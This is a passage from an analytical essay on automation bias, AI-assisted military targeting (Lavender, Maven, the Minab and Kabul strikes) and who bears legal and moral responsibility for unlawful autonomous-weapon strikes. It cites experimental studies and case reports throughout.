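Lost skill also raises *c*, since someone who rarely identifies vehicles unaided finds it harder to do so when it matters. An operator may also pick up the machine's faults. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. They also extended the bias to items that fell evenly between the two categories. An operator who has spent a year with the drone might herself come to see a dirt track as a sign of an army lorry.

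The belief that someone else has checked lowers *q* further. Suppose an analyst, a targeting officer and a lawyer would each catch 80% of mistaken targets if they worked carefully and independently. Only 0.8% of the mistakes would get past all three. If each assumes the other two have looked, and so catches only 30%, about 34% get through. One careful person working alone would let through only 20%.

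A less obvious reason for a low *V* is that wrongly letting a target pass has consequences for the operator, while wrongly confirming a strike mostly has consequences for strangers. If she lets an army lorry pass, her commander may hear about it within the hour from soldiers who came under fire from the shells it delivered. But if she confirms a strike on a civilian lorry, she may never find out about her mistake.

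Operators can trust an AI system too little, a problem known as algorithm aversion. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, cite research in which people grew more distrustful of a system after seeing it fail, even if it was normally very reliable. For example, an operator who saw a drone wrongly flag an ambulance as a target last week may now ignore its warning that a lorry is probably civilian.

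### Random advice about whom to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested how far people would follow worthless advice from a machine. They told participants to imagine a drone flying to twelve places, some occupied by enemies and others by civilians, and showed them pictures of children and of the devastation a strike can cause. Participants could not safely spare everyone, because in the scenario surviving enemies would go on to kill civilians.

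Each of the twelve trials went like this:

1. The participant saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for "enemy" or "civilian".
2. One of the photographs came back without its symbol. The participant said which symbol it had carried, and how confident she was.
3. A robot agreed or disagreed with her. It had introduced itself as able to process such images, but fallible. In fact its advice was random, and it disagreed in half the trials.
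4. The participant chose again, then decided whether to fire a missile.

The researchers never told participants whether they had been right. They ran the experiment with students in a laboratory and then with a broader group of Americans online:

| | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 135 | 423 |
| Changed the identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
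| Changed the decision about firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

After the robot disagreed with them, the online participants were less accurate than chance. But the falls of 18 and 24 percentage points apply only to the half of the trials in which the robot disagreed. Participants almost never changed their answers when it agreed, so their accuracy over all twelve trials probably fell by about 9 and 12 points.

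The robot's appearance made little difference. The students deferred as much to a robot on a screen as to a life-sized one standing two metres away. Online, people reversed their identifications in 67.9% of disagreements with a humanlike robot and 65.1% of disagreements with a plain machine that showed its answer in a text box. An army therefore can't expect to prevent over-reliance on its software by making the interface plainer.

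Participants were selective about when they deferred to the AI. Those who changed their answers had initially been less confident (about 49 out of 100) than those who kept them (about 66). Participants were also less willing to change an answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian".

The participants may also have been reasonable to change their answers, given what they believed. The online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Someone who thinks an adviser is better at a task than she is should usually follow the adviser when they disagree. The participants' mistake was to think so highly of the robot, and twelve trials gave them little chance to correct it. A robot that was right 90% of the time would have disagreed with the students in about four trials, assuming its mistakes were unrelated to theirs, compared with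 six for the random robot.

The experiment gives strong evidence that people who are unsure will assume a machine is competent even when it hasn't shown that it is, but weaker evidence that they would keep assuming so after seeing it fail.

### Friendly and enemy aircraft

In a study published in a journal in 2024, Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants saw a partly hidden aircraft for seven or ten seconds and decided whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. They then usually received a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer. The researchers attributed the recommendation to either an AI or a human analyst, and described that source as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training.

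People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they got a recommendation. After advice from the AI, the chance of changing an answer was about 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, rose to 25% for those with more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

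These percentages count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so they measure willingness to take advice more than bias. The participants also found the task very hard. In five practice rounds without time pressure, they averaged 2.65 correct answers, against the 2.5 expected from guessing, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by listening to an adviser.

#### Cadets at West Point

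In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who had been to university and were 25 or younger. Counting only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could see the right answer, they report these results for advice from the AI:

| | Cadets | Matched civilians |
|---|---|---|
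| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not change an answer when the AI's advice was right | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The percentages in the first row are small partly because they seem to be shares of all rounds with AI advice, right or wrong. Kahn and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to only the rounds with wrong advice. In that model, cadets followed the wrong advice 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%. Cadets still made this mistake about half as often as civilians, but one mistake in twelve cases is a lot if each case is a possible strike.

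Kahn and colleagues call the behaviour in the second row algorithm aversion and conclude that it was far more common than automation bias in both groups. That conclusion is doubtful, because most of the cadets who "did not follow" correct advice must already have had the right answer, with nothing to change. About half the advice was correct, so 44.4% of all rounds is nearly nine in ten of the rounds with correct advice, and the cadets had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from other reasons for keeping an answer. The number of cadets who rejected good advice that contradicted them is probably much smaller, but it can't be worked out from the table.

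The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to how often the matched civilians changed theirs. Officers should ideally give more weight to a better-tested adviser, as the cadets did, but a description of testing can mislead them if the tests were poor.

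Training may explain the cadets' better results, since West Point teaches all its students about AI. But the cadets were also better at the task, and more of them studied science or engineering. Chatbots had also become familiar in the three years between the two surveys. Kahn and colleagues controlled for several such differences but say they can't prove that training was the cause.

People seem more guarded about advice on moral questions. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions in military settings, participants often doubted that a robot could understand right and wrong. None of those who had a robot adviser wrote that they followed it blindly. This is somewhat reassuring for proportionality assessments, which end in a qualitative judgement. But people who defer to a machine don't always know they are doing it, and a commander who would never let software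 decide what is "excessive" may still accept its estimate of how many people are in the building.

### How far volunteers stand for trained crews

None of these participants could hurt anyone. Holbrook's students took part for course credit and his online participants for $4.50, while the cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1% of their course. Holbrook and colleagues state that their task does not resemble how armed forces identify targets. The task tested memory for a symbol, and participants who were unsure couldn't ask for a second camera angle or wait ten minutes.

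The results from West Point suggest that civilians overstate how easily a wrong recommendation would mislead an officer. Trained crews also know their equipment, and some know its particular faults.

In other respects, the experiments may understate the danger. No participant worked a twelve-hour shift or had a commander waiting for the next target. Most importantly, none spent months with a machine that was nearly always right, the condition under which Lyell and Coiera found automation bias to be worst. Experience could therefore make a crew better at noticing strange outputs but less inclined to look for them.

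The experiments all asked people to accept or reject a recommendation, so they tested errors of commission. A supervisor *on the loop* makes errors of omission, because the drone will fire at the lorry unless she intervenes. Kahn and colleagues note that their design couldn't measure these errors. They matter most for the autonomous weapons that still have a supervisor.

### Whether explanations help

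Showing operators why an AI gave its advice may not stop them from accepting wrong advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested explanations on three datasets, with an AI that was about as accurate as the people it advised. People working with the AI were more accurate than people or the AI alone. Explanations didn't add to that improvement, but made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation "regardless of its correctness".

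Earlier studies found that explanations improved decisions, but Bansal and colleagues point out that the AI in those studies was more accurate than the people. Anything that makes people defer to the AI more will then raise their scores. An army that tests explanations with a highly accurate classifier could therefore mistake its operators' greater deference for better judgement.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), however, reports that explanations can make people less likely to go along with a machine's mistakes. The two findings are compatible if the effect depends on how much easier an explanation makes it to check the machine's output. In the terms used above, an explanation encourages checking when it lowers *c*, but discourages it when it only makes the machine seem cleverer, which lowers *q*.

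An explanation is useful to an operator if it reduces the effort of checking the system's answer, and even one that is very easy to read may not do that. If a drone flags a lorry and draws a box around what it has classified as a gun barrel, the operator can see at once whether the box contains a gun or a drainpipe. If it instead displays a paragraph about axle spacing, canvas texture and traffic patterns, checking those details would take her longer than studying the lorry herself, and the amount of detail suggests that somebody has already checked. A short label such as "canvas cover" is quick to read, but she can confirm that the canvas is there and still not know whether the lorry belongs to an army.

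A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, as summarised by Kahn and colleagues, supports this account. It found that designs work best when they get people to engage critically with an output and verify it independently. Simplistic explanations and mentally demanding ones can both encourage misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. This is still a hypothesis for targeting, since these studies didn't use trained crews choosing real targets.

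Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the machine's answer, or giving them the answer only if they ask. They cite Zana Buçinca and colleagues, who reduced over-reliance with measures of this kind in a healthy-meal planning task. The idea is sensible, but the Holbrook team's own results are a reason not to expect too much of it. Every participant in their experiments, and in the aircraft studies, committed to an answer before receiving any advice, yet many still abandoned correct answers because they weren't sure of them. An operator who has only a blurred picture of the lorry needs other evidence, and time to get it, because looking at the picture for longer will not make her sure.

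### The Patriot and the *Vincennes*

In 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to the Patriot's tracking software and to the equipment meant to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. An error in an automated decision aid began a cascade of human and machine failures, which established practice made worse by favouring the automated settings.

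The crews' organisation had therefore made part of the decision for them. More generally, Kahn and colleagues argue that if an army's procedures require staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, senior officers are at fault, whatever the operator's psychology. Teaching operators about automation bias won't do much good if their standing orders require them to over-rely on the software.

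In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an error closer to under-reliance on a machine. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output and relied on their own mistaken judgement. Always deferring to the machine would have spared the airliner, but the same habit in a Patriot crew could kill a friendly pilot. Both crews needed a way to tell, within minutes, whether the system was right.

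### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

The systems journalists have described in Gaza and Iran are decision-support systems, so these cases are relevant to autonomous weapons only on the question of whether human checks work.

Israel has used a system called the Gospel to recommend buildings and equipment as targets in Gaza. Aviv Kohavi, who headed the Israeli army until 2023, said that it produced 100 targets a day during the war of May 2021, whereas analysts had previously found about 50 a year. The army attacked about half of these 100. The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, later identified a flaw in the system's data. Analysts had discarded intelligence on things they had examined and ruled out as targets, so the system had many examples of targets, few of anything else, and little opportunity to learn from people's corrections.

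A second system, Lavender, identifies people as suspected militants. In 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published testimony from six anonymous intelligence officers, which they also shared with the Guardian. The officers said the database had at one point linked as many as 37,000 Palestinian men to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. They said the army approved Lavender for wide use after checking a sample and finding it 90% accurate. One officer said of his own role, "I would invest 20 seconds for each target at this stage."

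If the sample was representative, and if 90% accuracy means that nine in ten of the listed men were militants, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were not. One person spending twenty seconds on each man could review the whole list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks, but at half an hour each the review would take more than nine years. An army would therefore need a large staff to review such a list carefully, but the officers describe pressure for more targets instead.

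The Israeli army denies much of this. It says it doesn't use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It describes the "system" as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Both accounts could be partly true, because tired officers may not carry out the independent examinations that the directives require. Outsiders can't settle the matter without the army's records.

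Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike were probably wrong, citing later work by Elizabeth Dwoskin of the Washington Post. On their reading, the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had agreed to accept. If so, the problem with Lavender is more one of policy than of automation bias. An officer who orders strikes knowing that one listed man in ten is innocent has accepted the system's error rate, much as another officer set the drone's threshold at 0.90. He isn't trusting the machine too much, so a more sceptical reviewer would not change his decision.

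### Maven and Claude in the war on Iran

The United States began its air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. Its staff chose targets with the help of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, intercepted communications and other intelligence. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), engineers had merged Maven with Anthropic's language model Claude in late 2024. The combined system let commanders list targets of a given type and rank them by importance.

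The main reports about Claude's role rest on unnamed sources. *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (The News International, 2026) carried a Washington Post account based on three people familiar with Maven, who said it was providing targets and priorities in real time. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes The Wall Street Journal as listing "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios" among Claude's uses. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, adds that the Pentagon was reportedly even using AI to evaluate whether strikes would be legal. Nobody has published an account of how it did that or how often officers disagreed with the result.

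Officials confirmed the use of AI in general terms. Klare quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of US forces in the region, as saying that AI tools helped staff "sift through vast amounts of data in seconds". Oninvest's *Anthropic's AI played a key role in U.S. strikes on Iran* reports that the Pentagon didn't respond to questions about Maven's part in the campaign and that both companies declined to comment.

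Speed is the best-documented aspect of AI-assisted targeting. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* puts the first day's strikes at more than 1,000 targets, ten times what was possible before Maven. That averages one target every 86 seconds, but reviewers may have had longer for each one, because many teams work at once and can prepare lists in advance. If fifty teams had shared the work and done it all that day, each would have had 72 minutes per target. Still, Craig Jones, who studies military lawyers at Newcastle University, told the Guardian that the machine recommends targets in some ways faster than "the speed of thought" (Fortune, 2026).

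#### The school in Minab

Two of the missiles that American forces fired on the first day hit a primary school in the town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound.

Early accounts played down the role of AI. Officials told the New York Times in March that the cause was probably human error, not new technology, and Klare, writing in May, still called AI's role unclear. But in September, officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation anonymously described an accumulation of small failures. They said the order for an overwhelming assault had shortened the time for finalising targets, the information about the site was out of date, the Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection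 staff, and people had relied too heavily on AI.

Other outlets have published more detail from the same officials, but all of it comes from a Bloomberg investigation, so their reports don't confirm one another. The evidence that the site had changed was several years old. Satellite images showed a wall between the school and the compound by about 2017, and a football field the following year. Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that an American analyst noted the changes in 2019, but in a separate system from the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as military.

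Some staff at the regional command expected Palantir's Maven software to catch flaws in the intelligence, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting such flaws, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. Nobody from the teams that assess risks to civilians reviewed the site. Palantir has since added a feature that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target.

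If the officials are right, Minab is a clear example of people who each believed that somebody or something else had checked. The staff thought the software would detect outdated intelligence, and its maker thought that was the government's job. The analyst who did notice could not have known that the note would never reach the people choosing targets. A more accurate classifier would not have helped much, because Maven may have correctly processed the record it had. An explanation that was easy to check might have helped, such as a line on the screen giving the date of the newest image of the site.

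The Pentagon has not released its report and says the incident is still under investigation. Officials who blame software or staff cuts ordered by politicians may be protecting their colleagues. Their reported remarks about over-reliance also concern Maven as a whole, not Claude, so Minab shouldn't be treated as evidence about language models in particular.

### When a good record weakens the check

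The evidence on automation bias supports Christie and colleagues' claim that people come to trust an accurate black box. But that trust also leads people to check its output less, so the machine's record of accuracy is a poor justification for relying on the machine and its operator together.

The number of wrongful strikes is

*e* × (1 − *k*)

where *e* is the number of civilian lorries that the drone flags and *k* is the share of those mistakes that the operator catches. Suppose that an old drone makes 40 mistakes in every 1,000 flags. Its operator has learned to be wary and catches 75% of them, so ten lead to strikes. A new drone makes only 20 mistakes, but after three good months the operator catches 25% of them, and fifteen lead to strikes. The machine has become twice as accurate and half as many civilians again are dying. These numbers are invented, and a large enough improvement in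 the machine would outweigh any loss of vigilance. But nobody can tell which has happened by looking only at the machine's accuracy.

A good record can still warrant trust in a narrower sense. If tests show that the drone's error rate on a given road would be acceptable without an operator, it doesn't matter much that the operator has stopped checking. An army that takes this view should say so, and defend the error rate without also counting her as a safeguard. If the error rate is acceptable only because she is there, the army has to know *k*, and it can't infer *k* from the fact that a person presses the button.

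Trainers could test how often an operator catches a drone's mistakes by mixing recorded images of known civilian lorries in with its ordinary flags, at the usual pace and towards the end of a shift, and counting how many she stops. If the drone fires unless she intervenes, they would count how many she lets through by doing nothing. They should also include army lorries that the drone has identified correctly, because an operator who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score. They would need to repeat the test after a classifier update or an increase in the rate of flags, because either could change the result.

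## Tracing responsibility after an unlawful strike

Suppose the operator's check fails, and the drone destroys a haulier's lorry carrying flour and kills the driver. If a soldier had fired at the lorry, investigators could begin by asking her why. Nobody can put the drone on trial, and states have agreed that accountability can't pass to a machine, so any blame must fall on people or the state they serve. Some philosophers think that if a weapon can learn, there may be nobody who deserves the blame.

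### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual specifies what the machine will do, so the operator accepts responsibility by switching it on. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible.

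This arrangement breaks down when a machine goes on learning after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how difficult each stretch was, and uses them to choose its route. The rover drives into a hole, though the operator never told it to go there. The programmer can say the algorithm was sound and the rover was acting on experience it gathered on Mars. Nobody had enough control over the rover to be responsible for what it did, and Matthias calls such cases the responsibility gap. He doesn't think giving up these machines is realistic.

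In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an intelligent aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow considers blaming the designers, the commander and the machine, and finds none satisfactory. The more autonomous the weapon is, the less its choices can be attributed to the people who built or sent it, and punishing a machine makes no sense. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death. Without that, he writes, we treat our enemies "like vermin". He also thinks the relatives of those killed are entitled to know who was responsible and why the deaths occurred.

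Sparrow accepts that wars include accidents for which nobody is to blame. He objects to weapons that would make this the normal result.

Sparrow and Matthias both assume a more independent machine than the lorry drone. Sparrow's aircraft has something like its own beliefs and desires, and Matthias's rover changes its own rules in the field. The drone's classifier is fixed at launch, so engineers could have tested the exact version that flew. *Warfare* (2026), a short reference entry on autonomous weapons, says that machines with anything like moral agency don't exist yet, only tools that people use. For today's weapons the gap is narrower than Sparrow's example suggests, but it remains because people can test a drone carefully and still miss a fault.

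### Who might answer for the machine

The commander is an obvious candidate for blame, since she chose to launch a weapon she didn't understand. *Warfare* suggests that whoever activated the weapon is a better candidate than the weapon itself, but concedes that blaming her for an unpredictable act may seem unfair. It seems less unfair to blame her for something she chose to do. A woman who drives blindfolded can't know which pedestrian she will hit, but she is to blame for driving. Similarly, a commander who never asks how the drone performs on dirt tracks is to blame for sending it to one.

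This reply doesn't apply to a commander who asked, received good test results and kept the drone within the tested conditions. If the drone then fails in a way nobody expected, she is like the technician in another of Matthias's examples, who loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm. Matthias says that in such cases society blames nobody and shares the cost, for instance through taxes and insurance.

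After a strike in war, the state is the natural body to bear that cost. It can compensate the driver's family and change its procedures even if no individual is guilty. That wouldn't satisfy Sparrow, who wants a person to answer for the death. Unless the state pays voluntarily, someone also has to establish that it broke a rule.

Armies could also assign responsibility in advance. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever the machine does. Arkin's responsibility adviser also assigns responsibility in advance, but for a single mission. A general who has to sign has reason to demand better tests. But criminal courts convict people for what they did and knew, not for agreeing to take the blame.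 The proposal is therefore more useful for assigning duties, such as resigning or explaining a death to the victim's family, than for establishing guilt.

Müller claims in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News* that these weapons make it easier to hold people accountable for war crimes. This is plausible partly because soldiers protect each other. *Warfare* cites research suggesting that up to 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines would not report a colleague who had injured or killed an innocent person. A drone's log can record a strike without depending on soldiers to report it, but the army that owns the drone decides what the log contains and who can read it.

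### What each legal route has to prove

To convict someone of a war crime, a prosecutor must prove both the accused's conduct and state of mind. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to direct attacks intentionally against civilians. The statute generally requires intent and knowledge, and a person knows a consequence in this sense if they are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. An officer who deliberately uses a drone to attack civilian lorries clearly meets this standard.

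Recklessness is more difficult. Suppose she realises there is a serious risk that the drone will mistake hauliers' lorries for army ones, and launches it anyway. In the Galić case, the Yugoslav tribunal's trial judges held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but negligence was not. The Rome Statute's general rule seems to exclude both. *Three lessons on the regulation of autonomous weapons systems to ensure accountability* (Boulanin and Bo, 2023) treats it as an open question whether recklessness, or a failure to act, can make someone guilty. The paper's example is a user who fails to suspend an autonomous attack that she expects to harm civilians.

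Measured error rates make this dispute more pressing. If the drone wrongly flags 2% of civilian lorries and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it attacks at least one of the next 200 is

1 − 0.98<sup>200</sup> ≈ 0.98

The officer can be almost certain that the weapon will hit some civilian, even though she doesn't know which one and wants it to hit only army lorries. A court would have to decide whether that near-certainty amounts to intent, or whether she should have treated the deaths as expected harm and weighed them under the rule of proportionality. Artillery raises the same issue, but the records probably wouldn't contain such an exact figure for the risk to civilians.

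Evidence of what the accused knew has to come from records such as signed test reports and warnings. Prosecutors may also need the drone's inputs and software version to show that a decision by the accused led to the strike.

*Command responsibility* makes superiors liable for crimes their subordinates commit. A prosecutor has to show that the superior had effective control over the subordinates, knew or should have known of the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Courts word the knowledge test differently. The doctrine fits autonomous weapons badly because a drone is not a subordinate in law and, having no guilty mind, cannot commit a crime. If a captain deliberately sends the drone against a village market and his colonel ignores the reports, the colonel may be liable. If the captain made an honest mistake, the colonel had no crime to prevent, though she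 may have broken duties of her own.

To establish *state responsibility*, a claimant has to show that the conduct was the state's and that it breached an international obligation. Showing that the conduct was the state's is usually easy, since under Additional Protocol I a state is responsible for everything members of its armed forces do. Showing a breach can be much harder. Boulanin and Bo report a debate about how far a violation of distinction has to be deliberate before the state is responsible. If it must be deliberate, an honest mistake about the flour lorry is not a breach, so the state owes the family nothing, and no individual is guilty either.

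Responsibility is easier to establish under the duty to take precautions, because an army can breach that duty without anyone intending harm. It can fail to do everything feasible to verify its targets, for example, by installing a drone's new software without testing it over the roads where the drone will fly.

| Route | What someone must prove | Explanation of the output | Record of inputs and versions | Record of human decisions |
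|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual war crime | The person's conduct, and her intent or knowledge (perhaps recklessness) | Sometimes useful | Usually needed to connect her conduct to the strike | Essential |
| Command responsibility | A subordinate's crime, and the superior's control, knowledge and failure to act | Rarely useful | May help to prove the subordinate's crime | Essential |
| State responsibility | Conduct of the armed forces that breached an obligation | Useful if people dispute whether the fault was foreseeable | Often the main evidence | Useful, but nobody has to identify a guilty individual |

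### A strike after a software update

Suppose engineers replace version 7 of the drone's classifier with version 8 on Monday. On Tuesday an officer lowers the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90, because too many army lorries are getting through. On Wednesday the drone, operating off the loop, destroys the flour lorry on a dirt track. An investigator would want these records:

| Record | What it can establish |
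|---|---|
| Sensor data, with time and position | What the drone detected, and what a person could have seen in the same pictures |
| Model version, with its weights and supporting software | Which classifier produced the score, so that engineers can run it again |
| Thresholds and other settings, with every change | Whether another setting would have prevented the strike, and who chose this one |
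| Test results for both versions | What people knew about the errors, and what they never measured |
| Mission limits | Whether the drone stayed within the area, time and type of target that somebody approved |
| Orders and intelligence | What the commander meant to attack, and what traffic she expected |
| Warnings, with proof of receipt | Who knew about the risk, and when |

The first three let engineers replay the decision. With invented scores, they might find:

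| Version | Score for the flour lorry | Attack at 0.95? | Attack at 0.90? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.62 | No | No |
| 8 | 0.93 | No | Yes |

The strike on the lorry happened only because both the engineers and the officer made changes. Each can truthfully say that the other's change was necessary, and the replay can't show which of them is to blame.

The classifier would behave the same way in each of the following cases, but other records might show who is responsible. If the engineers warned that version 8 was unsafe below 0.95 and the officer acknowledged the warning, she probably bears most of the blame. If the engineers knew about the problem and did not report it, they are to blame. If the army had no procedure for telling officers about updates, the people who run the system are at fault, and perhaps the state is too.

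Boulanin and Bo want states to set out a "scheme of responsibility" in advance, specifying what each person should do and where their role begins and ends. Here, a scheme might require whoever approves an update to state the lowest safe threshold, and might forbid officers to go below it. Investigators could then compare what people did with what the scheme required, instead of having to invent a standard after the death.

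#### What stays unknown

If nobody can explain version 8, investigators may never learn why it gave this lorry a higher score than version 7 did. Engineers might mask parts of the picture and find that the dirt track raised the score, or they might find no simple pattern. Not knowing the cause matters most for deciding whether anyone should have foreseen the mistake. A competent tester should have caught a response to dirt tracks, but perhaps no reasonable test would have revealed a response to an odd combination of shadow, dust and the angle of the cab.

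Engineers could also find out without an explanation, by running version 8 on 5,000 stored pictures of civilian lorries. If it flags 450 of them, an ordinary test would have revealed the fault, whatever caused it. If it flags only three, the case for negligence is much weaker, although the low count can't rule out a backdoor.

The replay also requires the exact software that made the decision. If the drone had kept learning in flight, as Matthias's rover does, the copy of version 8 at headquarters would no longer match the drone's software, and the drone would have had to transmit its current weights before the strike. An army that can't preserve those weights has a good reason not to let the drone learn in flight.

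### The Kabul strike of August 2021

People made all the decisions that led to an American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021. One missile hit a white Toyota Corolla and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid group. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport, and intelligence reports suggested the next attack would involve a white Corolla.

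General Kenneth McKenzie, who led U.S. Central Command, presented the first inquiry's almost minute-by-minute reconstruction of the day at a briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021). As many as six drones were watching a compound linked to Islamic State when the Corolla arrived there at 8.52 that morning. American forces followed the car for eight hours while Ahmadi collected passengers, stopped at offices and loaded the boot. The missile struck at 4.53 in the afternoon. The strike team took the large fireball that followed as a sign of explosives in the car, but later analysis found that a propane tank behind the car was the most likely cause.

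Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, then led a separate review. According to the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), his team interviewed 29 people under oath, including 22 directly involved in the strike. The team found no violation of law and attributed the deaths to execution errors, communication breakdowns and *confirmation bias*, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes.

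Confirmation bias could explain why an ordinary working day looked like preparation for an attack. Someone handed over a computer bag, and the airport attack had also involved a computer bag, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The driver was loading water containers, but an official told the first inquiry that the car had been loaded "carefully" and "gingerly", according to Airwars (2023), a group that monitors civilian harm. Micah Zenko, a political scientist who studies the drone programme, told The Intercept (2021) that everyone was "primed to look for another car bomb".

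Said told reporters that the video also showed a child at the compound two minutes before the launch, but that the operators missed the child (Roll Call, *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike*, 2021). Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* cites reports that CIA analysts had seen signs of children but their information didn't reach the operators in time. It calls Said's view that the children were easy to miss "remarkably generous".

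#### Who answered for it

McKenzie told his briefing that he was "fully responsible for this strike and its tragic outcome". Said called the failure an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people, and left any discipline to the chain of command. Two commanders, one of them McKenzie, then reviewed Said's report. Neither recommended punishing anyone, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *No Accountability for Kabul Airstrike That Killed 10 Civilians, Pentagon Says*. The Pentagon's spokesman said the strike was not the result of negligence, misconduct or poor leadership. In December, officials confirmed that nobody involved would face discipline, as Baldor (2021) reported in *No troops disciplined in US strike killing Afghan civilians*. Steven Kwon, who ran Ahmadi's aid group, called the decision "shocking".

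A very senior officer publicly accepted full responsibility, then helped to advise on the consequences, and faced none himself. His case is discouraging for anyone who hopes that accepting responsibility in advance will close the gap. Champagne and Tonkens's proposal would need somebody independent to decide what consequences the person who accepted responsibility must face.

The state didn't accept legal liability either. The Pentagon offered the relatives *ex gratia* payments, which a government makes without admitting a legal duty. In December 2021, Kwon was still criticising the Pentagon for not having paid.

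This result arose because responsibility was spread across many people and the officials who assessed it belonged to the institution that had carried out the strike, not because of opaque software. The same could happen with an autonomous drone, even if engineers could explain its every output.

### The standard for human explanations

Nobody can test the explanation "They mistook water containers for explosives because they expected a bomb" as engineers would test the claim that the drone relies on dirt, although it would probably satisfy Christie and colleagues' definition of explainability. To test the claim about dirt, engineers can remove the track from the picture and run the classifier again. Nobody can rerun 29 August without the bombing three days before, but investigators could have shown the footage to fresh analysts and told only half of them to expect a white Corolla. The published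 findings mention no such experiment.

Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Said's report is classified. The New York Times obtained 66 partly redacted pages of the first inquiry through a freedom of information request. According to the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*, the pages show that within three hours of the strike, analysts believed three children had died. On 1 September, General Mark Milley, the most senior US military officer, still called the strike "righteous".

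Even sincere accounts can be hard to interpret. McKenzie said that the team had not rushed the strike, because it had watched the car for eight hours, but also that there had been no time to study the driver's normal routine. Both statements may be true, but the first makes the error look like bad judgement, while the second makes it look like bad luck.

Investigators therefore accept weaker explanations from people than many critics demand from machines, and some of the difference is justified. The law on war crimes depends on what people intended and knew, and a soldier's testimony is evidence of that. Lawyers can cross-examine her, and a court can punish her if she lies. An explanation of a classifier is not evidence of anyone's intentions. It is also reasonable to demand more testing of a machine, because engineers can rerun it and because dozens of other drones may have the same fault.

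None of this justifies relying on human testimony where better evidence exists. Airwars describes a 2015 strike in Ramadi, Iraq, that killed a child whom the attackers had mistaken for "an unknown heavy object". Reviewers discovered the mistake when they watched the footage again on a 62-inch high-definition television. Reviewers could use stored footage to correct the drone's classification in the same way.

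### Whether correlation is enough to assign responsibility

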